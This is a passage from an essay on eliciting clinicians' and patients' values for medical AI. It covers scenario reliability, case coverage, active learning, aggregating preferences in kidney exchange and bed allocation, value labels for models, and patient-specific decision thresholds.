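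Scenarios that ask people to imagine being the patient are harder to interpret, but researchers can at least check whether readers are able to imagine it. Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, tested two stories on 36 students and staff before using them in a Dutch survey. The readers rated how well they could empathise with each situation on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.7 for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis and 4.6 for the parents of a newborn in intensive care with suspected sepsis. Readers found it harder to empathise with the life-threatening situation, which is the kind ethicists most often write dilemmas about.

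A high score would still not show that readers would make the same decision about a real baby in an incubator. A stronger test would compare clinicians' verdicts on written cases with their recorded decisions about similar patients. But a mismatch would not show which was better evidence of their values. A doctor might recommend intensive care in a written case but not for a similar patient because she realized what she values when making the real decision, or because no bed was free.

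The same uncertainty applies to the gap Page found between her students' stated priorities and their choices. She also describes an earlier study of Israeli social workers, 45% of whom ranked the protection of life as their most important principle. Their priorities still changed with the details of each case. Page attributes this to situational factors that affect decisions but that general principles leave out, so people can be sincere about their principles and still depart from them.

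People's choices are not always a better guide to their values than their stated principles. Someone who consistently favours lighter drinkers may be dismayed to learn this and may not want a machine to copy her. It would be better to show her the pattern and ask whether she endorses it than to assume that either her choices or her principles are correct.

### Getting more reliable answers

The simplest remedy is to ask again. If the nurse with a stability of 86% answers three times, the majority of her answers will match her usual choice with a probability of

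0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.95

For someone who leans only 60% towards one patient, the same procedure gives 0.65, barely better than the 0.60 from a single answer. Repetition therefore corrects occasional lapses but does little for people who are close to undecided. An "undecided" option suits them better, especially if they can add that the patients are too alike, that they need more information, or that someone else should decide.

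Repetition also takes a lot of time. In the larger kidney experiment, 1,227 participants passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three or more valid sessions, even though the researchers paid $12 an hour. Few hospital doctors would complete more sessions than these participants did. A hospital could instead repeat five or ten cases for each clinician, preferably ones where the choice is close, to estimate how far to trust the other answers.

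When answers change, designers need to know why before they choose a remedy. Keswani and colleagues point out that giving more weight to recent answers suits real changes of mind, while methods designed for noisy data suit random lapses. Suppose a surgeon becomes less willing to operate on frail patients because she has seen several of them left confused after an anaesthetic. Treating her new answers as noise would discard what she has learned. But if she was just tired in the last session, favouring her recent answers would preserve her mistakes. A one-sentence reason next to each changed answer would often be enough to tell these situations apart.

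Modeling each person separately avoids assuming that everyone reasons the same way, but the gain in accuracy was small in the kidney data. Sheraz and colleagues compared individual models with a group model in six tests. The individual models were more accurate in five, each time by less than two percentage points. Adding each participant's stability score to the group model changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point and sometimes lowered it.

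Models of individual people also have little data to learn from. A flexible model can represent thresholds that a weighted sum cannot, but it can also fit chance patterns that don't reflect the person's values. When McElfresh and colleagues trained neural networks on 20 answers per person, including choices to flip a coin, the networks fitted those answers almost perfectly. On the next 20, the typical network fitted slightly worse than a model that guessed at random. A simple formula and a conversation about where it goes wrong might work better for a clinician who has judged only a few dozen cases.

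### Whether rule authors are more consistent

The consistency of a written rule doesn't show that the person who specified it would give the same answer again. The exercise robot from the SLEEC research will always treat 26 degrees as too warm, even if the person who chose that threshold would have said 24 a week later. A formula fitted to a doctor's scenario verdicts is just as consistent once programmed, even if the doctor wavered. Formal specification can therefore look more reliable than scenario judgments, because the finished rule doesn't show that the answer behind it might have been different.

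People can be inconsistent about abstract principles. In Page's example, a person rates autonomy and non-maleficence as equally important, and non-maleficence and beneficence as equally important, yet strongly prefers autonomy to beneficence. Her students' answers also depended on how they were asked. When they ranked the principles directly, 50% put justice in their top two and 22% put autonomy there. When they compared the principles two at a time, justice and autonomy each received an average weight of 0.16.

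There is also some evidence that people's answers change over time. Boerstler and colleagues cite research in which answers to the moral foundations questionnaire, which asks about general moral considerations, were not perfectly stable when people retook it. Answering that questionnaire is a different task from writing a rule with triggers, exceptions and deadlines. Rule writers discuss their drafts and search for conflicts, which might make their conclusions more stable than a six-second choice between two patients.

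The SLEEC trials did not measure this, because nobody wrote rules for the same system a second time. As a simple repeat, the lawyer and the doctor who wrote 57 rules for the dementia robot could have reviewed them a month later, without seeing their earlier reasoning, and marked the ones they wanted to change.

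## Which situations the scenarios or the rules cover

Even consistent clinicians can judge only a limited number of cases, so a system built from their answers will soon encounter a patient who matches none of those cases. Rules have almost the opposite problem, because one sentence can apply to thousands of patients, including some its author never imagined.

### 150 cases and 3.9 million patient states

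The questionnaire planned at Hospital del Mar shows how small a set of judged cases can be. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues list the possible values of all thirteen patient features. Age has ten bands, and an index for complex tasks such as shopping and managing money runs from 0 to 8. Two features have five levels, three have three levels and the other six have only two. The number of possible patient states is therefore

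10 × 9 × 5² × 3³ × 2⁶ = 3,888,000

before anyone chooses a treatment. With 150 planned cases, that is one case for roughly 26,000 states.

Many of these combinations are impossible. For example, a patient who cannot eat or wash without help will not get full marks for shopping and cooking. But even if 99% never occurred, about 39,000 would remain, or 260 for each case. Some combinations are also much more common than others among real patients, so a hospital would learn more by counting how many of its last 1,000 patients resemble a judged case.

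Clinicians don't have to see every state, because a formula fitted to their verdicts can also score states they haven't judged. If each feature has its own weight, thirteen weights are enough to score every possible patient, and 450 verdicts might be enough to estimate them. However, thirteen features form 78 pairs, and the features in any pair might interact. For example, pain relief might matter more in an older patient. It matters most that the formula has the right form, both for patients who fall between the judged cases and for those outside their range.

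Suppose someone allocating kidneys subtracts nothing for a patient's first two drinks a day, then 1.5 points for each additional drink, up to a maximum of 6 points. If she judges only patients who have no drinks or six, a straight line that subtracts one point per drink fits her answers perfectly. The line is wrong between those cases, since it subtracts two points for two drinks when she would subtract none. It is also wrong beyond them, since it subtracts ten points for ten drinks when she would subtract only six.

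More cases would correct that line, but they can't make up for a variable that nobody recorded. The Barcelona team assumed, without testing it, that the diagnosis doesn't matter. If that assumption is wrong, even 1,500 cases would not help, because the clinicians would judge them all without seeing the diagnosis.

### How far a rule reaches

A rule covers every situation that its trigger describes. One autonomy norm from Hospital del Mar is that doctors must respect the patient's wishes about treatment. This norm applies to all 3.9 million states, although no clinician has judged any of them.

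A norm that covers many situations is useful only if it is worded correctly. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define autonomy as respect for the choices of autonomous patients, unless those choices clearly harm others, but the norm omits both conditions. Taken literally, it protects a delirious man's demand that nurses remove his drip and an infectious tuberculosis patient's refusal of treatment. A doctor who met either patient would probably notice the missing condition, but a program would apply the norm as written.

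A rule gives no guidance outside its trigger. The team found no norms for justice, so a program with only the team's rules would have no basis for choosing between two patients who need the last intensive-care bed. The checks for insufficient and over-restrictive rules can expose such a gap only if someone has already listed the harm or purpose concerned.

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. A fitted formula always produces a number, so a wrong guess about an unusual patient looks like a well-founded score. When a program applies a rule too literally, staff can trace the mistake to a sentence and rewrite it. A program can easily detect when no rule covers a situation, since no trigger applies, but the gap can still be unsafe. An exercise robot with no rule about chest pain might show the next exercise.

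### Choosing informative cases

Clinicians can judge only a few cases, so designers have to choose them carefully. The Barcelona team chooses cases by looking for value conflicts and then changing one feature at a time.

Keswani and colleagues combined these ideas in their interviews about kidney allocation. They asked each participant which features mattered. The interviewer then ran a short program that created two patients who differed on only two of those features, with one feature favouring patient A and the other favouring patient B. Each choice therefore had to reflect a trade-off between two features the participant had said mattered.

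But the result may not hold for other patients. Someone might give a patient's dependants more weight if the patient is young, so a comparison between two 70-year-olds would underestimate how much dependants matter to that person in general. The philosopher Shelly Kagan used the term "additive fallacy" for the assumption that each consideration always adds the same amount. Designers could check whether the weight changes by repeating the same trade-off with patients of different ages.

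### Using each answer to choose the next question

A program can also choose questions as it goes along, a method that researchers call active learning. Suppose a designer has narrowed a nurse's priorities down to two candidate formulas. Both give a kidney patient one point for each year of life gained, but one adds 2 points for each dependant and the other adds 6. The designer considers the formulas equally likely and has two possible questions:

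| Question | Patient A's advantage | Patient B's advantage | Choice if a dependant counts 2 | Choice if a dependant counts 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 more years, 2 more dependants | None | A | A |
| 2 | 8 more years | 2 more dependants | A (8 to 4) | B (12 to 8) |

Question 1 is useless, because both formulas predict the same answer. In question 2, suppose the nurse gives the answer that matches her real priorities 86% of the time, and she chooses B. The probability that a dependant counts 6 is then

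(0.5 × 0.86) ÷ (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.86

If she gives the same answer to another question of this kind, the probability rises to 0.97. Question 2 reduces the designer's uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy, from 1 bit to 0.58 bits, an information gain of 0.42 bits. A program can calculate the expected information gain for every available question and ask the one with the highest. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), which includes a case study on internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, describes information gain as the standard criterion for this choice.

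As in the kidney studies, informative questions are often close calls. If the true value of a dependant is 4 points, the patients in question 2 tie at 8 points each. An "undecided" option would help, because choosing it suggests that the true value lies between the two candidate values. In simulations, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

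### A test with COVID-19 policies

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive questions on real people. They asked 193 online workers to imagine working at a hospital in May 2020, when there weren't enough critical-care beds for everyone with COVID-19. The workers then compared policies for allocating the beds.

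The comparison showed each policy's results, including life-years saved and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in six age groups. The team had used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate these results for 25 policies that prioritized patients by age and days spent waiting. Because the results came from complete policies, participants never had to judge a combination of results that no policy could achieve.

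The team's method, robust elicitation, keeps every set of weights that fits the answers so far, with some allowance for inconsistency, and judges each policy by its lowest score under any of them. Suppose two sets of weights are still possible. A policy that scores 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other loses to a policy that scores 0.6 and 0.5, because its guaranteed score is only 0.3, compared with 0.5. The program picks the next question that would raise the guaranteed score the most if the person gave the least helpful answer.

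Each participant answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones. About half began with the adaptive questions and the rest with the random ones, and everyone did three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. In a final question, participants compared the policies the program recommended based on each set of answers. Of the 155 people who expressed a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the adaptive questions and 61 the one based on the random questions.

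This is a worthwhile improvement, since the whole questionnaire took an average of 6.5 minutes. But about four in ten of those with a preference still favoured the policy from the random questions. The study also did not test whether either recommendation was the person's favourite among the 25. About half the participants said they worked in healthcare, but they may never have allocated intensive-care beds. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the program can consider only the features listed in the comparison, and they suggest asking stakeholders to choose those features first.

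### When adaptive questions do not help

Adaptive questioning relies on assumptions about how people decide. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations that broke these assumptions one at a time. Simulated decision-makers answered up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers checked how well the weights fitted to those answers predicted the answers to 1,000 other comparisons. The table compares the better of the paper's two adaptive methods with random questions.

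| Problem | Adaptive compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Priorities change, 5 features | Usually better again within about 20 questions |
| Priorities change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| The person uses if-then rules, but the program fits a weighted sum | Slightly better with many features, no better or worse with few |
| The person considers features the program lacks | Advantage shrinks as more features are missing |
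| Answers vary, mainly on close calls | Still better |
| The person's weights vary from one question to the next | Hardly any advantage |

The second row is a concern for anyone planning a long questionnaire. An adaptive program continues to ask about trade-offs that seemed important before the person changed her mind, while random questions don't depend on earlier answers. Each simulation also usually broke only one assumption, which favors the method. A real clinician might break several at once by changing her mind, using thresholds and considering a feature the program lacks.

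Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers and letting the program consider interactions or if-then rules. A hospital could also include some random questions and not use their answers to fit the formula. If the formula predicted answers to the adaptive questions well but answers to the random ones badly, it would probably have the wrong form.

### Questions that could change the treatment

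A program can recommend a treatment without knowing everything about a clinician's values. If two drugs have the same effect on sleep, for example, it can choose between them without knowing how much the clinician values sleep. Giordani, Even and colleagues therefore choose the questions that reveal the most about which treatment is better, in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026).

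Their example is the choice between levodopa and dopamine agonists for treating Parkinson's disease. Patient records show how each drug affects 13 outcomes, such as tremor, mood and hallucinations, and clinicians choose between pairs of outcomes. The program combines these data to estimate, for each type of patient, the probability that clinicians would prefer the result of a dopamine agonist to that of levodopa. If the probability is above 50%, the program recommends the agonist.

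The team measures the cost of recommending the wrong drug as

cost = |2p − 1|

where p is that probability. If p is 90%, wrongly choosing levodopa costs 0.8. If p is 52%, it costs only 0.04, so more questions about that type of patient would bring little benefit.

This method chose treatments better than existing methods did with the same number of questions, in a test on semi-synthetic data built from a real group of Parkinson's patients. The questions are realistic because they use outcomes observed in those patients. But clinicians who are shown only outcomes from past patients may never get a question about a rare side effect.

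Giordani and colleagues show clinicians the patient's sex, age group and years since the disease began, but not the treatment or ethnicity. They argue that ethnicity may help predict how well a drug works but shouldn't affect whether tremor is preferable to cognitive decline. The Barcelona team hides the diagnosis for a similar reason.

### Values that no single case contains

Some values concern the pattern across many decisions. Suppose a nurse wants 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds to have equal chances of getting a bed. Her choice between one patient of each age then depends on who got the previous beds. If the last five went to older people, she might choose the younger patient, but a program given only this comparison will record a preference for younger patients.

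Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. Their examples include equal treatment and avoiding disproportionate harm to a protected group. They prove that comparing single cases cannot reveal the most strongly inseparable priorities, even if the program allows that a person may have them. Asking about more patients would not solve this problem. The problem also helps explain why the Barcelona team had so much trouble with justice.

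The COVID-19 study partly avoids the problem by comparing whole policies. Its participants could see each age group's chance of getting a bed and choose a policy that made those chances more equal. A written rule can express the same value directly, for example by limiting the difference between age groups' chances to five percentage points. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to state their priorities in words, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. I expect this to work best when people's stated priorities are fairly specific.

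### What generated scenarios leave out

Language models can write many more scenarios than busy clinicians can. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues were exploring the use of ChatGPT to write patient cases. They thought the early work was promising but still expected experts to guide it.

More cases don't necessarily mean better coverage, because a model may leave out the same things every time. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) point out in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that language models can find unusual cases in policies and logs, but researchers typically have to ask people directly about time pressure, incentives and unofficial workarounds. For instance, hospital policy might require two nurses to confirm a patient's consent, while everyone on the night shift knows only one is available. Nothing in the policy would lead a model to write a scenario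 about that shift.

Scenarios can also leave out options. A doctor who has to choose between operating and not operating can't propose a short trial of medication. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes one experiment in which participants choose between two responses to a dilemma, and another in which different participants are also offered compromises and alternatives that reframe the problem. Only five people judged each dilemma, too few to learn much about any one of them, but a hospital could use the same design with its own cases. If most clinicians chose the compromise when they could, their earlier choices between two extremes would be a poor basis for a formula.

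### Referring unfamiliar cases to a doctor

A system can measure how far a new patient is from the nearest judged case and, if the distance is too great, refer her to a doctor instead of guessing.

Suppose a hospital allowed the system to act only if a patient matched a judged case exactly or differed by one step on one feature. In the Barcelona list, a state has at most 20 such neighbours: one for each of the six features with two values, and up to two for each of the other seven. The 150 cases would cover at most

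150 × 21 = 3,150

states, or less than 0.1% of the total. The share of actual patients would be higher because patients cluster, but doctors would still receive a great many referrals. Allowing a greater distance would reduce the number of referrals and increase the number of guesses.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this trade-off mathematically. Their system can ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises AI doctors, what to do. They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

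loss of safety ≤ L × distance

L is the largest loss per unit of distance. Even small losses matter if the harm is irreparable. A system that avoids such harm with 99.9% of patients has a 37% chance of treating 1,000 patients without causing any (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Their general result is that, in the worst case, a system must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have prevented it. But if the mentor decides in a way that a program could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the system can ask less and less often while its safety approaches the mentor's. This is an argument for doctors to decide in reasonably regular ways, though a hospital would have trouble proving that its doctors do.

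A large number of features makes such guarantees much weaker. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to systems that must also perform well on their ordinary tasks. Ignoring constants, their limit on the average shortfall compared with the mentor, after T decisions described by n features, shrinks in proportion to

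1 ÷ T^(1/(2n + 2))

To reduce this limit to a tenth of its value, the system needs 10⁴ times as many decisions with one feature and 10²⁸ times as many with thirteen. The guarantee is for the worst case, and real patients are far more regular than that, but no hospital could rely on the guarantee alone with a feature list as long as Barcelona's.

Someone also has to define the distance between cases. Counting steps gives moving up one age band the same weight as losing all family support, and most doctors would probably disagree with that. Unlisted features are a worse problem because they add no distance at all. If infectious tuberculosis isn't listed, a patient who has it could match a judged case exactly and never reach a doctor. Programs that retrieve precedents can have the same problem, so staff need a way to refer patients whom the system classifies as familiar.

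Current medical models seem poor at recognising when to abstain. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites recent studies in which models rarely abstained where it mattered clinically, and in which a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would abstain. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the benefit of abstention as well established but finds little research on how users react to it. A doctor who gets no recommendation for one patient might, for instance, trust the next recommendation too much.

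Referral is easier to build into a system of rules. The people who write the rules can add a fallback that calls a nurse whenever no other rule applies, much like the curtain robot's call to a carer. The fallback would handle situations that no rule covers, but it would not help when a rule is applied too literally, because the fallback runs only if no other rule has been triggered. In either kind of system, the doctor's decision about a referred patient can become a new judged case or prompt a new rule. Coverage then grows with the patients who arrive, including those nobody thought to put in a questionnaire.

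## Combining many people's answers and serving the individual patient

When a doctor's decision about an unfamiliar patient becomes a precedent or a rule, it matters that another doctor might have decided differently. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 proposal in the medical journal NEJM AI, gives an example. A young woman is in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses oral supplements and has not increased her food intake in the past 24 hours, although her weight has been stable since admission. The question is whether to feed her through a tube against her will.

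Among clinicians, 47% emphasised the duty to protect the patient's autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed. Some recommended forced feeding, while others deferred to her or preferred to wait. Some also mentioned legal liability.

More clinicians would measure this split more precisely but probably wouldn't remove it. A designer could respond in several ways:

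| Method | Result for this patient |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | The system recommends the tube. |
| Average the value weights | The system recommends whatever a clinician with average priorities would choose. |
| Keep a profile for each group | The system shows what clinicians who put autonomy first would do, and what the others would do. |
| Leave the choice to the patient | The system respects her refusal, if she is able to decide. |

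If four in every hundred clinicians changed their minds, this majority would flip, and the recommendation would reverse for every later patient. At present, such patients see doctors with different views. Chandak and colleagues found that their 25 physicians often split, while individual models gave almost the same answer every time. They warn that one unchecked model would apply its priorities to patients on a large scale.

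Leaving the choice to the patient works best when nobody doubts her capacity to decide. Anorexia can distort how a patient thinks about food, so clinicians may disagree about whether her refusal is autonomous.

### An average that represents nobody

Averaging people's value weights can produce a result that matches nobody's, even though it looks like a fair compromise. Suppose Ruth gives autonomy a weight of 0.8, Omar gives preventing harm 0.8 and Lena gives fairness 0.8, and each person gives the other two values 0.1 each. The average weight of each value is one third.

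They consider three proposals. Each would improve one value by 3 points and reduce the other two by 1 point. Ruth's score for the proposal that improves autonomy is

0.8 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.2

and Omar's is

0.1 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.6

| The proposal improves | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.33 |
| Preventing harm | −0.6 | 2.2 | −0.6 | 0.33 |
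| Fairness | −0.6 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 0.33 |

A system with the average weights would adopt all three proposals, although two of the three people oppose each one. Each person would disagree with two of its three decisions. A majority vote would reject all three proposals, and each person would disagree with only one of those decisions.

The average can still be defended, because the supporter of each proposal gains 2.2 points and the two opponents lose only 1.2 between them. But this comparison assumes that a point means the same to Ruth as to Omar, which their choices can't establish. Yu and colleagues count the incompatibility of competing parties' utilities among the lessons decision analysis offers medical AI.

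Yu and colleagues describe the nominal group technique, in which people write down their preferences alone, share and discuss them, and then vote. The technique reduces the pressure to agree with the group, but they caution that the outcome may still not reflect individual preferences.

### Drawing a preference at random

In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. Suppose patient-donor pair 2 could swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both. Two patients get a kidney either way, so the choice needs a criterion other than the number of transplants. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) tested two ways of using public preferences to break such ties.

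The preferences came from an earlier survey in which 289 online workers compared eight types of fictional patient, two at a time. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. In the older method, researchers pool all the answers and give each type a single score, so that

chance of choosing A over B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

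The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks scored 1.000, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The formula predicts that people choose the healthy patient 81% of the time (1 ÷ 1.236). But an algorithm that maximises the total score, when breaking a tie between only these two patients, chooses the healthy one every time, even though people are predicted to choose the other patient 19% of the time.

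Freedman's method keeps this disagreement by estimating how the weights for age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to value the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. The donor's own views do not affect the weights. Most draws favour the healthy young patient, but some favour somebody else. Under both methods, the program must still arrange as many transplants as possible.

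Freedman simulated five years of daily matching 50 times with each method and with an algorithm that ignored preferences. For every transplant, the program recorded where the recipient's type ranked under the randomly drawn weights, from 1 (most preferred) to 8. The median average rank was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with the single score and 4.06 without preferences.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the random weights are used both to guide the new algorithm and to grade it. More usefully, all three algorithms matched about 62% of patients, so including minority views did not noticeably reduce the number of transplants. Under the single score, healthy young patients who rarely drank almost always got a kidney, while random draws made chances more equal across patient types. Freedman acknowledges that the online workers were not representative of society and lacked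 transplant expertise.

A lottery over preferences is reasonable when patients compete for something scarce, such as a kidney, because it gives those whom the majority disfavours a better chance. It would be a terrible way to decide whether to feed the woman with anorexia by force. Respecting her refusal doesn't deprive another patient of treatment, and few people would accept a random draw as a reason to override it.

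### Several value systems in one society

Researchers can also divide people into groups and estimate separate weights for each group. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) tried this with 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The team assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. It defined a more comfortable route as one with fewer changes and more frequent trains.

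The program learns how well each route serves each value, using one definition of each value for everybody. It assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict that traveller's choices, adjusts each group's weights to suit its members, and repeats these two steps. Occasionally it adds or removes a group at random, in case a different division works better.

With three groups, the averages over ten runs were:

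| Travellers | Weight for time | Weight for cost | Weight for comfort | Choices that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

When the program had to use one set of weights for everybody, it gave almost all the weight to comfort. Those weights describe the largest group but leave out what mattered most to the other 126 travellers. Part of the reason may be that when one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, the program could count either one as more comfortable, so it could attribute choices made for other reasons to comfort.

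The single set of weights fitted 80.7% of choices and the three sets fitted 84.5%. For a traveller who made nine choices, this is an improvement from about 7.3 correct predictions to 7.6. Some of that gain is automatic, because the program can use whichever of the three sets fits each traveller best. The choice of three groups was also partly a judgment. The team's index, which rises with better fit and clearer differences between groups, was highest for two groups, but the researchers preferred three because two fitted hardly better than one.

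The groups make sense. Business travellers were more common in the group that cared about time, and shoppers in the group that cared about cost, although the program had no information about the purpose of anyone's trip. The cost group also had below-average incomes. A hospital that found a similar pattern might infer a new patient's priorities from her income and offer poorer patients cheaper care without asking what they wanted. Assigning patients to groups based only on their own answers would be safer.

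*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. The researchers' program also learns a course of action for each group, but they have tested it only on synthetic problems.

### Labels for a model's values

A hospital that buys an AI system also needs to know whose priorities the system already reflects. For a 60-year-old man with lower back pain, a system designed for a hospital that earns money from each scan might recommend an MRI, while an insurer's system might recommend waiting and physiotherapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the patient can't easily tell that money influenced it.

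The NEJM AI paper proposes "Values In the Model" labels to reveal such priorities, much as food labels list nutrients. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led the paper, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, as part of a project on responsible AI in healthcare called RAISE. The labels would work as follows:

1. Researchers build a large library of patient cases in which values conflict.
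2. Clinicians, patients, insurers, hospital leaders, ethicists, public health experts and policy makers judge the cases. The library records how the answers divide within each group.
3. Testers give the same cases to an AI system and compare its answers with each group's.
4. The label reports the results, for example that the system agrees with most insurers more often than with most patients. Developers add any priorities they deliberately built in.

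Reporting a system's agreement with each group separately doesn't require the groups to agree, which is a major advantage over a single average. But a label that counts only agreement with majorities would hide close splits. In the anorexia case, a system that deferred to the patient would count as disagreeing with clinicians, even though 47% of them put her autonomy first. A better label would report the share of each group that gave the same answer as the system, averaged across cases. The system would then score 47% with clinicians on this case instead of zero.

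A label also holds only for the instructions used in the test. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes how GPT-4 recommended growth hormone for a short boy when a researcher asked for a paediatric specialist's perspective, but gave reasons to refuse it when asked for an insurer's. In another experiment, Kohane decided which patient should have priority in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients, then compared his decisions with those of three models. When he gave the models some sample decisions as guidance, GPT-4's answers moved closer to his and Claude's moved further away. Those models are now old, but a hospital that adds its own examples to a newer model would still need to retest it.

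The library would also need regular updates, because developers may train later models on the published cases. Majorities also differ between places, so Kohane's Human Values Project aims to compare models' decisions with those of different communities, including people in rural India and in Chinese and American cities.

### How far a patient's words move a recommendation

A label describes a system's general tendencies, but a doctor also needs to know whether the system will respond to an individual patient's preferences. Basu designed his experiment with patient statements partly to provide data for such labels. He wrote 13 versions of each of two cases. One version gave no patient preference, and the other twelve each included a patient statement, with a pair of opposing statements on each of six subjects, including risk, cost, and quality versus length of life. Four models answered each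 version once, for a total of 104 trials.

The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu expected eight of the twelve statements to move the rating in a particular direction.

| Model | Rating without a preference, cancer | Rating without a preference, heart | Average change after a statement | Statements with the expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
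| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.62 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 8 of 8 |

Patients' statements about risk moved the ratings most, by about 1.2 points on average, followed by statements about quality versus length of life, at about 1.1. In the heart case, GPT-5.2 and Claude started two points apart, which is more than any model moved on average after a patient's statement. Each model rated itself, so one model's 4 might describe the same treatment as another's 2. If the ratings are comparable, the hospital's choice of model would affect the advice more than the patient's wishes would.

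Basu's index also makes the models look less responsive than they were. It divides every change by 4, the full width of the scale. A model that starts at 2 can move down only one point, so even the most conservative response to a patient who wants gentler care would score only 25%.

Two of the six prompt changes increased the number of statements with the expected effect in the heart case from four to five out of eight. One made GPT-5.2 score each treatment against the patient's values, and the other made it report its own default priorities. A third change had a second model review the recommendation, but it could not have worked because the first model never received the review.

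The experiment has only one answer per version, so it can't separate the effect of a statement from random variation. The program that processed the answers also couldn't read three of DeepSeek's 26. Developers have since replaced these models, and Basu plans a larger study with 20 to 30 cases, repeated answers and clinicians as judges.

### One answer, one threshold

A patient's wishes have a more predictable effect when they set a number in a formula. Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a spot on a scan is cancer, and the patient considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unneeded follow-up. Without a follow-up, the expected harm is 9 × p. With one, it is 1 × (1 − p). The follow-up is therefore better when

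9 × p > 1 − p

which means that p must be above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 patients with exactly that risk, following up everyone would cause 90 unneeded follow-ups. Following up nobody would miss 10 cancers, which also count as 90.

Yamin and colleagues used the same inequality to infer a doctor's priorities from her decisions. Here, the patient's stated priority determines the decision threshold. Someone who considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad gets a threshold of 5%, and someone who considers it four times as bad gets 20%.

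The formula also shows what an existing threshold implies. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about work by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors, gives 80% as an example of a fixed threshold and suggests 90% or more for a patient who wants to avoid treatment. An 80% threshold means that an unneeded follow-up is four times as bad as a missed cancer, and a 90% threshold means that it is nine times as bad. Hardly anyone would agree with either ratio if the follow-up were a biopsy.

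Patients still need to be asked a question that produces a usable number. The article suggests asking whether they agree that a possibly missed cancer is worse than possible complications from surgery on a harmless tumour. Agreement suggests that a patient considers the missed cancer worse, but doesn't show by how much. A scenario could ask whether she would want a biopsy if 10 out of 100 people with the same scan had cancer, and the 10 could then be changed until she was undecided. *Patient Perceptions of Breast Cancer Risk in Imaging-Detected Low-Risk Scenarios* (2018) describes a related survey at five medical centres, which used scenarios about low-risk findings to study when women wanted a biopsy.

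According to Stanford HAI, patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected systems that left the doctor out, even if the software used the patient's own values. They preferred that the doctor see the probability and set a threshold that reflected the patient's wishes.

"Focus groups" may be a loose description. The published data come from *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI in cancer screening* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed members of groups affiliated with those two universities and Johns Hopkins. People who join advocacy groups have probably thought more about their care than most patients. The survey asked how AI should be involved in screening, so it is evidence about the doctor's role, not about whether patients can give a reliable ratio. A 2025 survey described by RSNA, a society of radiologists, had a similar result,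 with fewer than 5% of patients comfortable with AI alone interpreting their mammogram.

A single ratio also treats all missed cancers as equally bad, although some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. And the threshold is useful only if the probability is accurate. If the program reports 10% for patients whose real risk is 4%, a patient with a 10% threshold will get follow-ups that she would have declined.

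### Burden, ability and other patients

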